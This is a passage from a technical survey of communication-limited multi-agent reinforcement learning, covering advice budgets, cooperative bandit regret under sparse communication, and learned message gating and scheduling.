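| No advice | −35.0% | −33.0% | −42.4% | −29.9% |
| Random half of steps | +5.6% | +15.9% | +13.9% | +37.0% |
| Uncertain Q-values | +9.7% | +12.1% | +17.0% | +40.1% |
| New states | +17.0% | +10.8% | +22.5% | +26.5% |
| New advice | +20.3% | +17.1% | +23.3% | +31.4% |

Advice novelty has the best average final score with both budgets, but its lead over state novelty is weak evidence for the method. With 50,000 pieces of advice, the two didn't differ significantly in any game, and with 250,000 they differed significantly only in Breakout. The late-teacher test is stronger evidence.

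The student using advice novelty learned more slowly when its advice budget was five times larger. The area under its curve was smaller in all five games, by 17% in Space Invaders. The paper had tuned η for the smaller budget, and none of the rules takes account of how much advice is left. The best η also ranged from 0.001 to 0.05 across the games, so a designer has to search for it again for each new task.

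In a team of learners, advice novelty could have a problem that these tests don't cover. If A gets poor advice from a beginner, its predictor learns that state just as it would after good advice, so A becomes less likely to ask again once its teammates have improved. The problem would ease only gradually, as the predictor forgets the state.

### Learning when to ask and what to advise

A designer can avoid setting thresholds by having the agents learn when to communicate. In *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues, 2018), each of two agents has one policy for the task, one for asking for advice and one for giving it. The asking and advising policies are neural networks, while the task policies are simpler learners.

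The asking policy receives the agent's observation and its Q-values for every action, and decides whether to send a request. The advising policy receives the asker's observation, the asker's Q-values and the adviser's own Q-values for the asker's situation. It then recommends an action or declines. The adviser can recommend an action because the asker should try it, even if the adviser wouldn't take that action itself.

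Training alternates between two phases. First the agents learn the task from scratch using their current asking and advising policies. Then a central trainer improves those policies.

The choice of reward for the advising policy was critical. Omidshafiei and colleagues first tried the task's own reward. The advisers learned to recommend the best action every time, so the team scored well while the advice lasted, but the askers learned little and did badly without it. The reward therefore had to measure the asker's progress. The most effective of the six measures they tried gives 1 if the asker's highest Q-value is above a set threshold after it has learned from the advised action, and 0 otherwise.

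The method was tested on a two-action repeated game, a hallway 17 squares long, and a 17-by-5 room. In the last two, the agents had to reach opposite goals. The table shows the area under the learning curve.

| Method | Repeated game | Hallway | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 272 | 36 | 22 |
| Importance advising by trained experts | 45 | 39 | 48 |
| AdHocVisit | 244 | 38 | 22 |
| AdHocTD | 184 | 26 | 26 |
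| Learned advising | 443 | 71 | 79 |

In the hallway, agents learned to recommend the opposite direction to their own. This solves a problem that the football method left open, where a robot that always goes south tells its teammate to go south too. Learned advising also did best, and importance advising scored zero, in tests where the two agents numbered their actions differently, so that "action 1" might mean up for one and left for the other.

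Omidshafiei and colleagues set no hard cap, but they tried subtracting 0.5 from the advising reward for each piece of advice. Both agents advised each other without this penalty, but when it was applied, one did most of the advising and the other mostly stayed silent.

The table leaves out the training that the advising policies needed. They took roughly four to six rounds to settle, and the agents relearned the task in each round. AdHocVisit needs no such training, but the comparison with it covers only the results after the policies were trained. The training may be worthwhile if the policies also work on later tasks. In one test, policies trained on one version of the room raised the area on a related version from 24 to 68 without further training.

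The result also depended heavily on the reward. In the hallway, rewarding any of the other five measures of progress led to worse final performance than giving no advice.

The method is hard to extend beyond two agents because an asker must then decide whom to ask and how to combine conflicting answers. Omidshafiei and colleagues suggested majority voting or a learned score for each teacher, but left the problem for later work. The number of possible asker–adviser pairs also grows from 2 with two agents to 6 with three and 90 with ten, and the central trainer has to work out which advice helped whom. According to İlhan and colleagues, a 2019 extension to neural-network task policies was also limited to two agents. The need for a central trainer makes the method harder to use with decentralised learners, and agents that learn to advise each other this way may struggle with an unfamiliar partner.

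### Sending batches of experience

Castagna's *expert-free online transfer* replaces frequent advice with occasional batches of experience and needs no trained teacher. Each experience contains the state, action, reward and next state from one step, along with the agent's uncertainty about that step.

1. After a set number of episodes, the team chooses one agent as the source, either the one with the lowest average uncertainty or the one with the best recent rewards.
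2. Every other agent calculates its own uncertainty about the experiences in the source's memory.
3. It selects a fixed number of them, for example those where its uncertainty exceeds the source's by the most.
4. It trains its own network on the selected experiences.

If the source's uncertainty about a step is 0.1 and the receiver's is 0.7, the difference is 0.6 and the receiver will probably select the step. If the receiver's uncertainty is 0.15, the receiver probably won't select it.

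Castagna also changed the measure of uncertainty. Ordinary random network distillation takes only the state as input, so an agent that has often stood in front of a goal gets a low uncertainty score there even if it has never tried shooting. Castagna's version gives both networks the whole experience. In a test with predators on a grid, an agent repeated one action 250 times and then switched to another. The new measure jumped at the switch, while the ordinary one stayed flat. Because the extra information is available only after a move, the new measure is better suited to sorting past experiences than to deciding whether to ask before acting.

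In a football game with three learning attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, each agent selected 100 experiences every 400 episodes. Castagna found in an earlier version of the work that, over the last 5,000 of the 20,000 episodes, the team scored about twice as often as agents that shared nothing. A team advised by three trained experts did much better at first, scoring in about half its attempts from episode 7,000, but the gap had narrowed considerably by the end.

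In a pole-balancing task, agents generally did better selecting 5,000 experiences at a time than 500. In a predator-prey game, 500 was usually better, though the differences were small. Castagna suggests that predators spend a lot of time in empty areas where no action achieves anything, so a large batch contains many useless experiences. In a simulation of 200 shared taxis in Manhattan, where separate agents learned to manage different zones, sharing experiences slightly reduced the number of passengers served.

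Castagna's budget limits how many experiences an agent learns from, which can be far fewer than it receives. To select 100 experiences, the receiver has to calculate its uncertainty about everything in the source's memory, which held up to 25,000 in the football game. Each experience contains about 200 numbers, so the source might have to send 5 million numbers for each transfer. The receiver could send its two uncertainty networks to the source instead, but that would also use bandwidth.

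Castagna compared the method with a form of action advice based on İlhan and colleagues' work and found similar performance in the pole-balancing, predator-prey and taxi tasks. In this version, an agent asks only when it is the most uncertain member of the team, so all the agents have to share their states at every step. Castagna calculated that this could take 30 million messages in the football game and didn't test it there. Sending the source's whole memory 45 times would take less than a tenth as much data. But in İlhan and colleagues' original method, agents compare their uncertainty with a fixed threshold and send nothing when they are confident, so the comparison overstates how much data action advice needs.

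### Choosing the best request, and charging for it

A learner that relies on a threshold still faces the timing problem of the three-state example. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this problem by having the learner collect a set of states and then ask an expert about the one it is most uncertain about. The learner stores the advice and follows it with some probability when it applies again. This method needs no threshold, but the expert must be able to advise on a state the learner is no longer in.

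*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (2026) presents a method for learners that consult a language model. The method combines a hard budget with a price for each call, and predicts how much the advice would improve the learner's choice. The version for neural networks estimates uncertainty by sampling several plausible sets of weights for the network's last layer and comparing the Q-values they produce. The learner also stores answers for reuse. Despite its title, the paper treats the neural-network version's confidence limits as formal guarantees only if they have been calibrated and tested as such.

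A penalty for each request could help with the oversized budgets in the Atari tests, because a learner might stop asking with 200,000 requests still unused. This depends on predicting the benefit of advice well, taking into account that too much advice can harm the learner's own exploration.

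## Teams facing the same slot machines: how few messages keep learning fast

The rules for advising footballers, predators and neural-network learners come without any proof of how much a given budget slows learning. Researchers do have such proofs for a much simpler task, the *cooperative bandit*. Several agents face the same row of slot machines, called *arms*. At each step, every agent pulls one arm and receives a random reward between 0 and 1. Each arm's average reward is fixed and the same for every agent, but the agents don't know it at the start. *Individual Regret in Cooperative Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barnea, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2024) gives the example of networked computers that each have to find the best hardware settings.

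A bandit has only one state, so a teammate's experience always applies to every agent. The agents also don't compete for arms, so the remaining question is how often to share results.

Let μ* be the average reward of the best arm and μ(v,t) the average of the arm that agent v pulls at step t. The agent's *individual regret* over T steps is

$$R_v(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mu^* - \mu(v,t)\big)\right]$$

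Each pull of an arm whose average reward is 0.1 below the best arm's adds 0.1 to regret, whatever reward that pull gives. *Group regret* is the sum of regret over all the agents. T is called the *horizon*.

A team can have low group regret while one member does badly. *Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues, 2023) describes methods in which a leader does almost all the exploring and incurs almost all the regret. That may be acceptable for a company that cares only about total revenue, but in a drone swarm, one drone that flies badly can crash into the others.

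### Ten agents, two arms and a million steps

Suppose ten agents each choose between two arms for a million steps, and the arms' average rewards differ by 0.1. With a good learning method, a single learner's regret after T steps grows roughly like ln(T)/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the arms. Here that is 13.8/0.1, or about 138. If the team pools every result, its total regret has the same leading term, so each agent loses about 14.

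A *communication round* is one occasion when all the agents exchange messages. If ten agents each write to the other nine, a round takes 90 messages.

| When the agents share | Rounds | Messages | Group regret, leading term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 1,380 |
| After every step | 1,000,000 | 90,000,000 | 138 |
| When the elapsed time has doubled | 20 | 1,800 | 138, or at most about twice that |

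Over a million steps, sharing at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on takes 20 rounds. The team sends one fifty-thousandth as many messages as it would by sharing at every step, and keeps most of the benefit. If the agents reported to a coordinator that replied to each of them, a round would take 20 messages and the whole schedule 400.

The expression ln(T)/Δ leaves out a constant that depends on how the rewards vary. Suppose one arm pays 1 with probability 0.5, the other pays 1 with probability 0.6, and both otherwise pay nothing. A formula in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy Tails* (Dubey and Pentland, 2020) then gives a leading term of about 68 for the best possible method. Practical methods usually lose more than 138, because they keep trying an arm until there is strong evidence against it.

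The example also assumes that messages reach everyone at once. *Distributed Multi-Agent Bandits Over Erdős-Rényi Random Networks* (2025) considers agents in a ring whose links work only some of the time. If each of N agents can reach a neighbour with probability p at each step, a message takes about N/p steps to travel round the ring. With ten agents and p = 0.5, that is 20 steps, or 200 pulls across the team, which could increase the group regret in this example by as much as 20. The delay matters little over a million steps but would matter a lot over a few hundred.

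### Why the agents can wait

The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of results. After 1,000 pulls of an arm that pays out half the time, the typical error is 0.016, and after 2,000 it is 0.011. The second thousand pulls reduce the error by less than a third, so an agent can keep using the old average for a while without being far wrong.

Doubling also limits how much the team can lose by waiting. At worst, the agents collect enough evidence to reject an arm just after a round and can't combine it until the next one. By then they have pulled the arm about twice as often as necessary, which roughly doubles the regret.

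*Communication-Efficient Collaborative Regret Minimization in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karpov and Zhang, 2023) proves a general version of this. If the time between rounds grows by a factor of λ each time, a team of K agents needs at most log(KT)/log(λ) rounds, and the upper bound on its regret is proportional to λ. With λ = 10, the ten agents need only seven rounds, but their regret could be ten times as high, which would cancel the advantage of having ten agents.

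Karpov and Zhang took their schedule from research on *batched* learning, where a single learner gets its results in groups, as in a clinical trial. A team can copy any such method by dividing each batch of pulls among its members and holding a round of communication at the end of the batch. The messages can be short, since each agent only has to send its number of pulls and total reward for each arm.

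Agents can also save messages by sharing only the information crucial to good performance, mainly results from exploration, as in *When to Call Your Neighbor* (Madhushani and Leonard, 2021). The number of messages then grows like log T instead of T, where T is the number of rounds, while group regret stays of the same order as with constant sharing.

### Rejecting arms together

Barnea and colleagues analyse a method called *cooperative successive elimination*, in which agents send messages only to their neighbours in a network. At each step, an agent does the following:

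1. It drops any arm that a neighbour has reported as rejected.
2. It calculates the average reward of each remaining arm from every result it has observed or heard about.
3. It puts a *confidence interval* around each average, a range that very probably contains the true value.
4. It rejects an arm if the top of its interval is below the bottom of another arm's.
5. It pulls the next remaining arm in a fixed rotation.
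6. It sends its neighbours the new reward, any rejections, and all the messages it received in the previous step.

With m agents, A arms and n known results for an arm, the interval extends on each side of the average by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(3mTA)}{n}}$$

In the example, the logarithm is 17.9. To separate two arms that are 0.1 apart, each side of the interval has to shrink to about 0.05, which takes about 14,300 results per arm. If all ten agents share results immediately, each has to pull the worse arm about 1,430 times, for a regret of 143. A lone agent has to pull it about 12,500 times, for a regret of 1,250. Cooperation reduces each agent's regret almost ninefold. Both regrets are about ten times the leading term because the intervals are so cautious.

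The same calculation works for the doubling schedule. The agents have enough evidence after about 2,870 steps, but the next round, the thirteenth, comes at step 4,096, so each agent loses 205 instead of 143. Only one arm is left after that round, so the remaining seven rounds would waste messages.

The published guarantee is much weaker than these estimates. Barnea and colleagues prove that no agent's expected regret exceeds

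$$\sum_{a}\frac{512\ln(3mTA)}{m\Delta_a} + 64A\sqrt{\ln(3mTA)} + 16A^2 + 1$$

where Δ_a is how far arm a falls short of the best. For the ten agents, this comes to about 9,800 each. It is still well below the 50,000 that an agent would lose by choosing at random, but the theorem is more useful for showing how regret changes with the size of the team than for predicting its value. The paper includes no experiments.

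### Why distant agents don't have to keep in step

The limit above doesn't depend on the shape of the network, as Barnea and colleagues set out to prove. Earlier limits on individual regret included a term that grew with the *diameter*, the largest number of links between any two agents. In a ring of 1,000 agents, the diameter is 500. With two arms and a million steps, the paper's own diameter-based limit for that ring includes a term of 16,000, while the corresponding terms in the limit above add up to about 670.

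The difficulty is that an agent on one side of the ring may have rejected an arm that an agent on the other side is still testing. The proof shows that agents close enough to matter come to test the same arms without any extra messages. Suppose agent A rejects one arm and then rejects nothing more for 400 steps. Every agent within 100 links hears about A's earlier rejections during the first 100 steps. None of them can reject a further arm before step 200, because the news would reach A by step 300 and A would then reject the arm too. So between steps 100 and 200 they all test exactly the same arms as A, and their results reach A before the 400 steps are over.

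Agents farther away can't help in that time, but A doesn't need them when two arms are easy to tell apart, because it needs few results and nearby agents supply enough. If the arms are harder to tell apart, A takes longer to reject one, so results from more distant agents have time to arrive.

### Short messages or few rounds

In the method's basic form, agents send messages at every step, and these can become long because agents forward everything they receive. Barnea and colleagues reduce this communication in two ways.

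One version limits each message to a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents times the number of arms. The agents communicate along a tree, a network without loops, so that no result reaches an agent twice. Each message carries running totals for one arm. To avoid delays, the agents follow a timetable. At time step t, an agent d links from the root sends its totals for arm a towards the root if t + d leaves remainder a after division by A, the number of arms. One step later, the message has reached an agent one link closer to the root. The sum t + d is the same for that agent, so it can send its totals for arm a immediately. A message waits only where it turns back down the tree, for at most A steps. The limit on regret keeps the same form.

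Another version allows communication in only about log T of the steps. The agents work in phases, each twice as long as the one before. In each phase they form groups, send their results up to the group's root, receive a list of the remaining arms, and then test those arms in silence. Groups also grow from phase to phase, so nobody spends long waiting for distant results while the phases are still short. The regret limit becomes

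$$O\left(\frac{\log A}{m}\sum_a \frac{\log(mTA)}{\Delta_a} + A\log A\,\log(mTA)\right)$$

The leading part is larger by a factor of log A, which makes little difference with two arms but more with a thousand. Both versions also need all the agents to agree on a tree beforehand, whereas in the basic method an agent only has to know its neighbours. Barnea and colleagues leave open whether a team can combine short messages and few rounds with the original limit on regret.

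### Communication that stops

Yang and colleagues' method, *DoE-bandit*, starts a round of communication only when an agent detects that its estimate has changed, whereas a fixed schedule starts rounds even when the agents have nothing new to share.

At each round, the agents pool their results to calculate a common average for an arm. Each agent then keeps a private estimate, assuming that its teammates' new results look like its own. It compares this estimate with the common average whenever its tolerance has shrunk by a factor β since the last check. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, the agent collects the others' totals and sends out a new average. All the agents pull the remaining arms in the same order, so each one knows how many results the team has without asking.

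The agents also notify one another when they reject an arm, and they stop communicating once only one arm is left. The number of messages therefore depends on how hard the arms are to tell apart, and a longer horizon doesn't increase it. With M agents and K arms, it is at most of order KM log(1/Δ). Using the settings from their experiments, Yang and colleagues' formula gives a limit of about 330 messages for the ten-agent example, excluding a term for cases where a confidence interval misses the true average.

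These savings can make learning much slower. An agent widens its confidence intervals by a factor of 2αβ + β, where α sets the tolerance, to allow for results it hasn't received. Yang and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 3, which makes the intervals nine times as wide. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of results, so the team needs 81 times as many results to reach the same width. Ten agents produce results ten times as fast as one, so each would take about eight times as long to reject the worse arm as a lone agent using ordinary intervals. With α at 0.1 and β at 1.1, the team needs only about 1.7 times as many results, but the limit on messages rises to about 2,500.

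In the experiments, 50 agents chose among 100 arms for 30,000 steps, and the arms' averages came from click rates on online advertisements. DoE-bandit sent the fewest messages of the six methods compared, but its group regret was higher than that of three of the others, including Madhushani and Leonard's. Yang and colleagues say this is because elimination methods generally do worse in practice than methods that favour the arm with the highest plausible average. The wide intervals may be a bigger cause. With intervals nine times the usual width, agents that pulled every arm equally often for all 30,000 steps could reject only arms whose averages were at least 0.47 below the best arm's.

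DoE-bandit also assumes that every agent can reach every other without delays or lost messages. If one agent missed a rejection notice, it would pull the arms in a different order from its teammates, and their counts of the team's results would be wrong.

Charging for messages can produce a doubling schedule that nobody set in advance. In *Pay to Learn, Share to Earn* (K J and Singh, 2026), players buy each other's results from a central server at a price B per purchase. A player buys results for an arm only if it is still unsure whether that arm is the best, and only if the new results number at least B times those it already has. With B = 1, each purchase at least doubles the player's data on that arm. A player makes on the order of log T purchases for the best arm, which it pulls nearly all the time, but only on the order of log(log T) for each other arm, because it pulls those only about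 log T times and that number can't double very often.

But the purchases are a small part of the communication. Every player uploads every result to the server, which pays for each upload and sends out all the players' pull counts for free. In the ten-agent example, the players make ten million uploads, and as with the footballers' unanswered requests, no buying cost limits them.

### What no schedule can avoid

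Dubey and Pentland prove that however much the agents communicate, group regret in any connected network must grow at least like ln T, with the same leading term as for a single learner. A team of ten can therefore reduce each member's share to a tenth of a single learner's regret at best. The proof assumes that the agents' method works reasonably well on every bandit problem, which excludes a team that always pulls arm 1 and does well only when that arm is best. It also assumes that each message is a fixed, reversible function of what the sender has done and observed.

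Karpov and Zhang's lower bound concerns the number of rounds. For any method that uses R rounds, there is a problem with two arms where the group regret is at least about

$$\min\left\{K,\,(KT)^{1/R}\right\}\cdot\frac{1}{\Delta}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. For ten agents and a million steps, KT is ten million, and its seventh root is 10. With seven rounds or fewer, the formula gives the same regret as for ten isolated agents. With 20 rounds the factor falls to 2.2. These figures show only the general pattern, because the constants in the proof are too small to settle how many rounds a team of ten really needs.

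The proof uses the fact that if there are few communication rounds, at least one interval between them must be long compared with all the time before it. The gap between the arms can be just too small for the agents to detect with what they know when that interval begins, so each agent has to find the better arm almost alone during the interval. Letting the agents decide as they go when to hold the next round doesn't help.

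This is compatible with DoE-bandit, whose communication doesn't grow with the horizon when the gap is fixed, as Yang and colleagues assume. Karpov and Zhang allow the gap to shrink to about 1/√(KT) as the horizon grows. With a gap that small, log(1/Δ) is about half of log(KT), so DoE-bandit's communication grows with the horizon too.

In *Distributed Bandit Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2019) count the numbers sent instead of the rounds. They prove that if M agents send fewer than M/3,000 numbers in total on average, there is a problem on which the agents do no better, in order of magnitude, than isolated agents. For a team of ten, this rules out only methods that average less than one number per 300 runs. The result is more informative for very large teams, where it means the total has to grow in proportion to the number of agents.

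Their own method comes close to this minimum. The agents work alone for the first T/(MK) steps, which is 50,000 in the example, and reject the clearly bad arms. They then divide the remaining arms among themselves at random and report only their best averages to a server, which replies without delay. In total they send on the order of M log(MK) numbers, regardless of the horizon.

This guarantee covers the least favourable gap, where cooperation helps less. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the group regret is 14,100 for ten isolated agents and 4,500 for the cooperating team. The team gains a factor of only about three, the square root of ten, because with its extra results, its least favourable gap is smaller than a lone agent could detect.

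A team may want to find the best arm by a deadline rather than earn as much as possible along the way. *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction* (Tao, Zhang and Zhou, 2019) studies how much faster a team can do this with a given number of rounds of communication. For a team of K agents, about log K rounds are enough for nearly the best possible accuracy within a fixed time. A laboratory that only wants to know which treatment to recommend could therefore set the number of rounds by the size of its team, not the length of the trial.

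All these results also assume that each arm's average reward stays the same. *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits* (2026) drops this assumption and lets rewards change in any way, even to the agents' disadvantage. For agents that exchange messages only with their neighbours, the lower bound on regret includes a communication term that grows like √T. Adding agents doesn't reduce that term unless it also improves the connections between them.

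### When teammates change the rewards

In most team tasks, an agent's rewards change because its teammates are learning, a problem called non-stationarity. When robot B switches to a different landmark, robot A's old results become misleading, and counting them more carefully doesn't help.

Xiong and Singh (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication constraints*, study agents that can read a shared store of everyone's actions and rewards only during communication rounds. Between rounds, each agent continues to update its policy without seeing what the others do or what rewards they receive.

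The theory starts with *potential games*, where any change one agent makes to its policy changes its expected reward and a score common to the whole team by the same amount. The simplest case is a game where everyone receives the same reward. The agents aim for an approximate *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount ε by changing its policy alone.

Agents can reuse old data through *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to records that have become more likely. If B used to go south with probability 0.2 and now does so with probability 0.4, A counts each record of B going south as two. If the probabilities of three teammates' recorded actions have all doubled, the weight is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. As the policies move further from the old ones, a few records with huge weights begin to dominate the estimate.

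Xiong and Singh propose *base policy prediction*. The agents use their latest estimates to predict their policies over the next several updates. They collect data under each predicted policy and share all of it in a single round. At each later stage, A reweights the data collected under the prediction for that stage, which should be much closer to the team's real policies than the old policies are. If B's probability of going south has risen from 0.2 to 0.4 and the prediction was 0.38, the weight is only 1.05.

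Either of two conditions starts a new round:

- **Drift:** for some agent and action, the estimated reward has moved too far from its value at the last round. The permitted difference shrinks in proportion to the number of updates since then.
- **Time:** the agents have made too many updates since the last round. Apart from logarithms, the maximum grows like ε to the power −1/4.

No extra messages are needed to check these conditions, because each agent has enough shared data to work out everyone's current policy for itself.

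The method makes 2/ε updates. Dividing that by the longest permitted interval gives the order of the number of rounds, ε to the power −3/4, and Xiong and Singh prove that the drift condition doesn't raise it. For ε = 0.01, there are 200 updates and, leaving out constants, about 32 rounds. The same calculation for earlier methods that reach a Nash equilibrium gives between 10,000 rounds (ε to the power −2) and ten billion (ε to the power −5), before multiplying by a factor for the number of actions. For the method with the lowest figure, that factor is the number of combinations of all the agents' actions, which grows exponentially with the size of the team. The new method uses about 316,000 samples, so each round has to carry roughly 10,000 of them, and the saving would look much smaller if communication were measured in bits instead of rounds.

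The proof also holds only if each agent's best action beats its second-best by a fixed margin at every stage of learning, and each agent keeps choosing its best actions with at least some minimum probability. A designer can't easily check these conditions in advance, because they depend on which policies the team passes through.

### Ten rounds instead of 5,000

In one experiment, three agents with ten actions each played a potential game for 5,000 episodes. Agents using base policy prediction communicated every 500 episodes, ten times in all, and did as well as agents that shared rewards after every episode. Two simpler methods that also communicated ten times did worse. In a congestion game with communication every 30 episodes, base policy prediction earned the most reward. Agents that ignored the age of their data settled on a poor solution, and agents that used ordinary importance sampling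 became unstable.

Xiong and Singh then added prediction to MAPPO, a widely used method for training teams of neural-network agents. They tested it on two simulated movement tasks, one of them a version of the landmark task, and on three StarCraft battles. When rounds were ten times less frequent, the teams learned more slowly but reached a comparable level. Ordinary MAPPO with equally rare rounds failed to converge.

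The StarCraft teams had frequent rounds until they won 30% of their battles, because sparse data made it hard to get started. The reported intervals therefore apply only to the later part of training. The experiments also used fixed intervals between rounds, so the results support base policy prediction but don't test the two conditions for starting a round. The results also don't put a limit on how many messages a team may need while acting after training.

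### How much of the bandit result survives

Agents can also learn with few messages when the environment has many states. In *federated* reinforcement learning, each agent works in its own copy of the same environment, so its actions don't affect the others. *Gap-Dependent Bounds for Federated Q-learning* (2025) proves that communication cost grows only logarithmically with the horizon T, and that the log T term doesn't depend on the number of agents, states or actions. *Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also achieves logarithmic communication cost, and its method had the lowest regret of the federated methods compared in a simulated environment. *Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends the logarithmic cost to tasks where a fixed set of features describes the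 states, and proves that extra agents speed up learning.

Xiong and Singh partly apply the doubling idea to team tasks in which agents share one environment with many states. Their agents check the shared data 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps after the last policy change, and compute a new policy only if they have visited some state at least twice as often as before. Even so, the number of rounds grows like ε to the power −3/4, where ε is the permitted error, and also depends on the number of states and the length of an episode. Halving the permitted error multiplies the rounds by about 1.7, whereas doubling the horizon of a bandit adds only one round to a doubling schedule.

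The tenfold saving for ten agents doesn't carry over to settings where agents affect each other, because it relies on every result being equally useful to everyone for as long as the team keeps learning. In those settings, A's record of going north describes the reward for going north with the teammates A had at the time.

The guarantee about the final policy is also weaker. A bandit team eventually finds the best arm, but Xiong and Singh's agents may stop at a joint policy that no single agent can improve by changing its own behaviour. Suppose two robots carrying a table can leave through one of two doors. They earn 1 if both go right, 0.5 if both go left, and nothing if they choose differently. If both have learned to go left, either robot loses 0.5 by switching alone, so this outcome satisfies the theorem even though the pair earns half of what is possible.

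## Trained teams that must act on few or short messages

Advice and shared results help agents learn, so a robot that has mastered its task no longer needs them. But for as long as the team works, it needs messages about things a teammate can observe and it can't, such as where robot B is heading behind a wall.

### A message as an action with a cost

Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, treat a message as one more action. At each step, every agent observes what it can, sends a message or stays silent, reads its teammates' messages and then acts. The team's reward for the step has two parts:

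$$R = R_A(s,a) + R_\Sigma(s,m), \qquad R_\Sigma \le 0$$

Here s is the state, a the agents' actions and m their messages. R_A is the task reward and R_Σ is the penalty for communicating. A message brings no direct reward, so it is worth sending only if it improves a teammate's later actions enough to raise the task reward by more than the penalty.

How hard it is to compute the best plan for such a team depends on what the agents can observe and what messages cost.

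| Messages | Each agent sees the whole state | Agents see it by pooling observations | Pooled observations leave gaps | Nobody observes anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Costly | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Free | P | P | PSPACE | NP |

These are standard classes of difficulty, and each problem is among the hardest in its class. For P, computing time grows like a power of the problem's size. For the hardest problems in NP and PSPACE, every known method can take exponential time. Goldman and Zilberstein (2008), in *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs*, note that the hardest problems in NEXP are generally believed to take double-exponential time. For example, 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps is about 4 billion for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6.

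Free messages help because the agents can tell each other everything, which makes the team equivalent to a single agent. Messages make no difference in the first and last columns, because the agents either already know everything or have nothing to tell.

The result for costly messages covers every possible cost, including costs so high that no agent would ever send a message, so in the worst case the problem must be as hard as having no messages. A team whose messages have a low cost may face a much easier problem. Pynadath and Tambe point out that the results for free messages also hold wherever sharing all information is still the best policy.

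### Two helicopters and a radar

In Pynadath and Tambe's example, two helicopters, an armed escort and a transport, cross enemy territory. A radar stands at one of eight positions on the route, and neither helicopter knows which. The escort destroys the radar when it gets there. Until the transport knows the radar is gone, it has to fly very low, at half speed. The transport may see the explosion itself, or the escort can send a message.

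Pynadath and Tambe varied the penalty for sending the message from 0 to 1, and how often the transport can see the explosion from never to always. For each of the 121 combinations, they compared simple rules with a *locally optimal* one, which sends the message exactly when its expected benefit at that moment is at least as large as the penalty.

One of the simple rules came from STEAM, an earlier system for coordinating teams. STEAM sends a message when

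$$\tau \cdot C_{mt} > C_c$$

where τ is the probability that some teammates miss the news, C_mt is the cost of the resulting confusion and C_c is the cost of the message. If τ is 0.5, confusion costs 0.7 and a message costs 0.3, the escort sends it, because 0.35 is more than 0.3. The table shows how much reward Pynadath and Tambe found that each rule loses compared with the locally optimal one.

| Rule | Average loss | Largest loss |
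|---|---|---|
| Never send | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| Always send | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| STEAM, low cost of confusion | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium cost of confusion | 0.083 | 0.587 |

The model's rules explain the largest losses. When the transport can't see the explosion, the escort's message saves it seven steps on average. Silence is therefore most harmful when the transport can't see the explosion and sending carries no penalty. The loss is then 0.700, so each step saved is worth 0.1. Always sending is most wasteful when a message carries a penalty of 1 and the transport sees the explosion anyway.

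STEAM's weakness is that, for a given message penalty and visibility of the explosion, it either always sends the message or never does. With a penalty of 0.75 and a transport that can't see the explosion, the message is worth sending only if the radar stood at one of the first three positions, where it saves eight or nine steps. At positions farther along, it saves at most seven.

The locally optimal rule makes this distinction, but it must sum rewards over every possible sequence of states and observations. With ten states, five combinations of observations and ten steps, there are 50¹⁰ sequences, or about 10¹⁷.

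Goldman and Zilberstein reduce the computation by letting the agents plan separately between exchanges. When one agent decides to communicate, all the agents share what they have observed, the team incurs one penalty, and each agent starts a new individual plan. If each agent heads for its own goal between exchanges, computing when to communicate takes only polynomial time. The resulting plan may be worse than the best joint plan. The method assumes that no agent's actions affect how another moves or what it observes, so it does not cover two robots that might block each other in a corridor.

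### Gates, schedulers and triggers

Planning requires a complete model of the task. Teams without one have to learn when to communicate.

A *gate* lets an agent decide whether to send each message. In IC3Net (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2019), agents learn this decision along with the task. Agents that share a reward and face no penalty for sending messages have little reason to withhold them. When Canesse and colleagues ran IC3Net on cooperative tasks, its gates stayed open practically all the time. A later method, Gated-ACML, uses differences in Q-values to estimate whether a message would help, and drops messages whose difference is below a threshold.

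A *scheduler* chooses which agents may send. In SchedNet (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2019), only some of the agents transmit at each step, much as devices on a wireless network take turns. This limits traffic at every step, which suits a channel that fails when too many agents transmit at once, but an agent with useful information may have to wait.

With an *event trigger*, an agent sends a message only when something has changed enough. Suppose B reports its position, then stays silent until it is more than two squares away. On a straight walk of twelve squares, it sends four further messages instead of twelve. While B is silent, A knows that B is still within two squares of its last report. ETCNet, the method in *Event-Triggered Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication under Limited-bandwidth Constraint*, trains its triggers with a penalty derived from the bandwidth limit.

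Some recent gates also account for the budget. In *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, every message is one of 16 four-bit codes. Each agent estimates the whole team's message rate from its own, so tracking bandwidth requires no extra communication. Removing this estimate from the gate lowered performance by 4.8%, and removing the estimate of how much coordination the task currently required lowered it by 12.3%.

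*Early to Share, Late to Save* (2026) uses a gate to decide when agents navigating in pairs send messages under a hard cap. The gate calculates a probability of sending from the agent's memory of the route and the number of messages left. The agent sends if this probability is above 0.4 and the budget hasn't run out. Unlike a fixed threshold on state importance, the gate can therefore become more selective as the budget shrinks, as the best rule does in the three-state problem.

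### Turning a cap into a price

Suppose a designer wants a team to send at most b messages per episode on average. If R is the total reward and M the number of messages, the problem is

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[M] \le b$$

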